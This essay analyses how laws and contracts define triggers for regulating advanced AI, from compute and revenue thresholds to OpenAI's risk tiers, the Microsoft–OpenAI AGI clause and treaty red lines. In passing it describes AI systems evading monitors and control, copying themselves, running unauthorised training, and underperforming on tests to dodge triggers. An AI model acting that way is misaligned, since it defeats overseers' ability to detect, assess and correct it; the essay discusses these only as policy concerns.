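Developers with models in the systemic-risk class can show that they meet their duties by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who follow the code define measurable "risk tiers" in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached. So computing power determines who the law covers, and the companies write the functional definitions themselves.

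OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, to comply with both the EU code and California's law on advanced AI. The document sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it, because OpenAI considers its approach there exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

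The top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, so the argument in July over what "hardened" and "many" mean could happen again, this time with a regulator that can impose fines.

The wording of the tiers also no longer matches the size of the harm. The new document covers any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far less than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework, but it keeps nearly the same capability tiers. A model below the top tier might still be able to cause $2 billion in damage. OpenAI couldn't identify such a case from the tier alone, but it could still catch it because it also assesses the remaining risk.

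OpenAI defines its tiers for loss of control by comparing models with people. A Tier 2 model is "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks" and can reliably evade detection. A Tier 3 model is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, can work alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out evasion of control. These definitions assume that skill at projects and skill at evasion rise together. If Heron could fool every monitor but lost track of any project longer than a week, it would meet only half of the Tier 2 definition, and OpenAI doesn't explain how to classify it. Yet the ability to fool every monitor surely matters more for loss of control than the ability to complete long projects. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects to change them.

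The regulator has to rely heavily on what companies report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the computing power a developer used and its models' evaluation results. Computing power would be much easier to verify than evaluation results.

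### California, New York and Congress

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, uses thresholds for training compute and developer revenue, neither of which measures what a model can do. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

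The law uses functional definitions to describe what developers must guard against. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that evades its developer's control, and serious misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's document paraphrases the misconduct as acts that, "if conducted by a human, would constitute a crime" such as murder, extortion or theft. Courts can use this comparison with humans because it depends on whether the system did something criminal law already forbids, not on how clever the system is.

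New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

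U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, and could modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to meet these three conditions.

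The second condition is much weaker than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and most later ones. Its use of "match" and "most domains" puts it closer to what Morris and colleagues call Competent AGI. The bill's superintelligence is roughly AGI that can also work alone and change itself. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" make the definition even easier to meet, since it is hard to prove that a capable coding system couldn't plausibly do something.

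Under the senators' bill, a developer would have to submit to government testing if its system took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The testing programme would use this definition to help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence. A vague definition does much less damage in an investigation than as the trigger for a ban or a licence, where the parties could argue about each condition for years. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when the new Congress begins, unless it passes first.

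### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of the method. The computing power used to train a model correlates with what the model can do, and using less of it generally produces a weaker model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, it is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can help check it. Training that uses more computing power also costs more, so the rules fall on companies that can afford them.

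One Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs at most about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁵ operations therefore takes at least 53,000 chip-weeks, for example 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. Inspectors can find that many chips, or their electricity bill, without seeing the model.

But the relationship between operations and ability keeps changing. Suppose that a leading model of 2023 took 10²⁵ operations to train. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so three years later the leading models would use 64 times as much (4³). Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so by 2026 a developer could reproduce the 2023 model with 1/27 of the operations (1/3³), or about 3.7 × 10²³.

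By 2026, a threshold of 10²⁵ would be 64 times too low to pick out the leading models and 27 times too high to catch everyone who could reproduce the abilities of 2023. Moving it either way would make one of these errors worse. Lawmakers who want to cover the "most advanced" models, as the EU puts it, have a reason to raise the threshold, while those who fear one particular ability, such as helping a novice make a virus, have a reason to lower it.

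Some models also escape because of how their developers made them. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four routes:

- **Fine-tuning:** a developer improves an existing model with a small amount of extra training.
- **Reuse:** a new model learns from an old one, as in distillation.
- **Expansion:** a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again.
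- **Inference:** the finished model uses more computing power each time it answers.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still recommended counting only the compute used in the main run, because fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much and developers repeat it many times. That was reasonable in 2024, but developers have since begun to use far more compute for reinforcement learning after the main run. The EU and California both count later training, which now looks like the better choice.

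Counting the operations used in later training misses improvements that require no training, such as GPT-6 Astra's better result on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness. Compute thresholds can also miss small specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a separate one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither California's law nor the EU's presumption has a separate threshold for such models.

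A revenue threshold also misclassifies some developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing would stay below California's $500 million threshold however dangerous the model it trained. It would still have some duties as a frontier developer, but not the heaviest. Conversely, a large retailer that trained a big, harmless model would have to write a safety framework for it.

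How much these errors matter depends on what the trigger does. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to work only as a first filter that makes developers notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine which safeguards are necessary. Under that arrangement, the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake has to do some extra testing. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, which is a reason to set the threshold low if the regulator has enough staff to deal with the results.

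### The AGI clause

The best-known attempt to give "AGI" legal force was Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology, so Microsoft's rights would end once AGI arrived. The text stayed secret until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defined AGI in nearly the same words as OpenAI's Charter, as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

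A definition that suits a mission statement can work badly in a contract, because the gaps in the Charter's wording matter much more once money depends on them. OpenAI had said that its own board would decide when it had reached AGI, although the company stood to gain from the answer. By early 2026, OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, an obligation that would largely end if it reached AGI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*.

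*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies, which The Information reported the next year. It counted AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was an improvement as a contract term because accountants can measure profits, though people laughed at it. But "able to generate" still required a forecast, and profit has little to do with general intelligence. A narrow system that was very good at selling advertising could pass, while a system that made brilliant scientific discoveries would fail if it gave them away.

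In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Independent verification addressed the conflict of interest, a problem that Aguilera Briones's audit of definitions covers, but it didn't give the experts a better definition. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition was unchanged.

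Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the AGI condition with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Under the old terms, Brockman's remarks about AGI five months after the change might have started a dispute worth billions.

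Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster such as a hurricane. Early bonds had vague terms, and one reinsurer spent five years in court with bondholders over a 2008 storm. Newer bonds often pay out on something anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a named place. That makes the terms clearer, but the insurer gets nothing if a storm floods a city without reaching the specified wind speed. Compute thresholds are also easier to check than vague terms, but they can miss a capable model trained with less compute.

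Buyers of biotech companies take a different approach, often promising the sellers an extra payment if the US drug regulator approves a medicine by a certain date. "Safe and effective" is as open to argument as "outperforms humans", but a public body with its own standards and staff decides for everyone whether a medicine qualifies. The OpenAI panel would have had to invent its standards while two of the world's most valuable companies waited for its decision.

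### Red lines between countries

Treaties are even harder, because no regulator has authority over the parties and each side has reasons to hide what it can do. Under the red line that scientists proposed in 2024, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This describes the danger clearly, but it has at least two problems as a treaty term.

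One is approval. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. Suppose an engineer tells a group of AI agents on Monday to make the training software faster, and by Friday they have made 400 changes that nobody has read. If approving the goal is enough, the red line forbids almost nothing that companies want to do. Otherwise, leading companies may be crossing it every week.

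The word "able" is also a problem. Copying a file is trivial, so any agent with access to its own files arguably has the ability already. A workable version would need the missing parts of a functional definition. For example, a system would cross the line if it could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep the copy running for 30 days without help. Testers could check this with versions of the RepliBench tasks, but they would need access to the model, and few governments would let a rival's inspectors test their best models. A ban on the act of copying would be easier to write, but other countries might learn of a breach only after the copies had spread.

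Even a government may not know what AI systems its own companies have. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that public institutes tested models only before release and had no way to track those developers used internally. They recommend that developers promptly tell their home governments about any catastrophic risks they discover, and that developers detect any unauthorised training runs by their own AI agents. Developers would have to monitor computing power to detect such runs, so even a functional red line would depend on that monitoring in practice.

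Arms control negotiators have faced this choice before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismometers in other countries could estimate the size of an explosion, although danger doesn't begin at 150 kilotons. The two sides still argued about the accuracy of those estimates for years, and the treaty didn't take effect until 1990, after they had agreed on better measurements. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the size of training runs. It would be harder to verify, because training runs don't produce seismic signals that other countries can measure, and it would gradually weaken as algorithms improved.

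In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", a term the two countries left undefined. The lack of a definition does little harm in a dialogue and may even help, since neither side has to reveal its worries in order to talk. But it would be dangerous in a binding agreement. If one country meant a system better than any individual and the other meant one better than 30,000 experts working together, the second could keep developing AI long after the first had stopped, and both could believe they were complying.

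### Arguments for each kind of trigger

| Trigger | Known before training? | Who can check it | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Inspectors with chip, cloud or electricity records | Distil a larger model, or use more computing power per answer |
| Revenue | Mostly | Accountants | Delay sales |
| Rank among AI models | No | Anyone who can run the tests | Underperform slightly on every test |
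| Functional ability | No | Testers with full access to the model | Test with a weak harness |
| Comparison with people | No | Testers with a human sample | Choose favourable people and tasks |

People who want human comparisons in law have a serious argument. A rule about systems that match people in general would cover harms that nobody had thought to list. Voters and legislators understand such a rule at once. Courts also routinely compare people's behaviour with human standards, for example when they decide whether a surgeon showed the skill of a competent surgeon.

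The comparison works in the surgeon's case because the court judges one operation after it has happened, with experts on both sides. A legal trigger has to classify whole systems in advance, when there is no single operation to examine. Comparison with humans can still work for a narrow task. For example, a hospital could agree to pay a supplier only if its software finds at least as many cancers as two named radiologists in the same 1,000 scans, with no more false alarms. The contract specifies the people, the task and the conditions, which the term "human-level" leaves open.

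The argument for functional triggers is that they target the harm itself. They would cover a small biological model that compute thresholds miss and exempt a huge but harmless one. Critics usually reply that regulators can't afford the tests. Lawmakers could make developers pay for them by copying the EU's presumption, so that any model above a certain size counts as able to carry out a serious cyberattack unless its developer shows otherwise. But ruling out even a low success rate can take hundreds of failed attempts. As models improve, few developers would manage it, and the functional trigger would become a compute threshold.

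One functional trigger is easy to apply. A law can take effect when a system actually does something, as the EU's and California's rules on reporting serious incidents do. OpenAI's models broke into a real company in July, so nobody had to estimate whether they could. According to Uuk, the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed in response. Such triggers are hard to dispute and fairly hard to evade, provided someone notices and reports the incident. They don't protect against harm that is irreversible the first time it happens.
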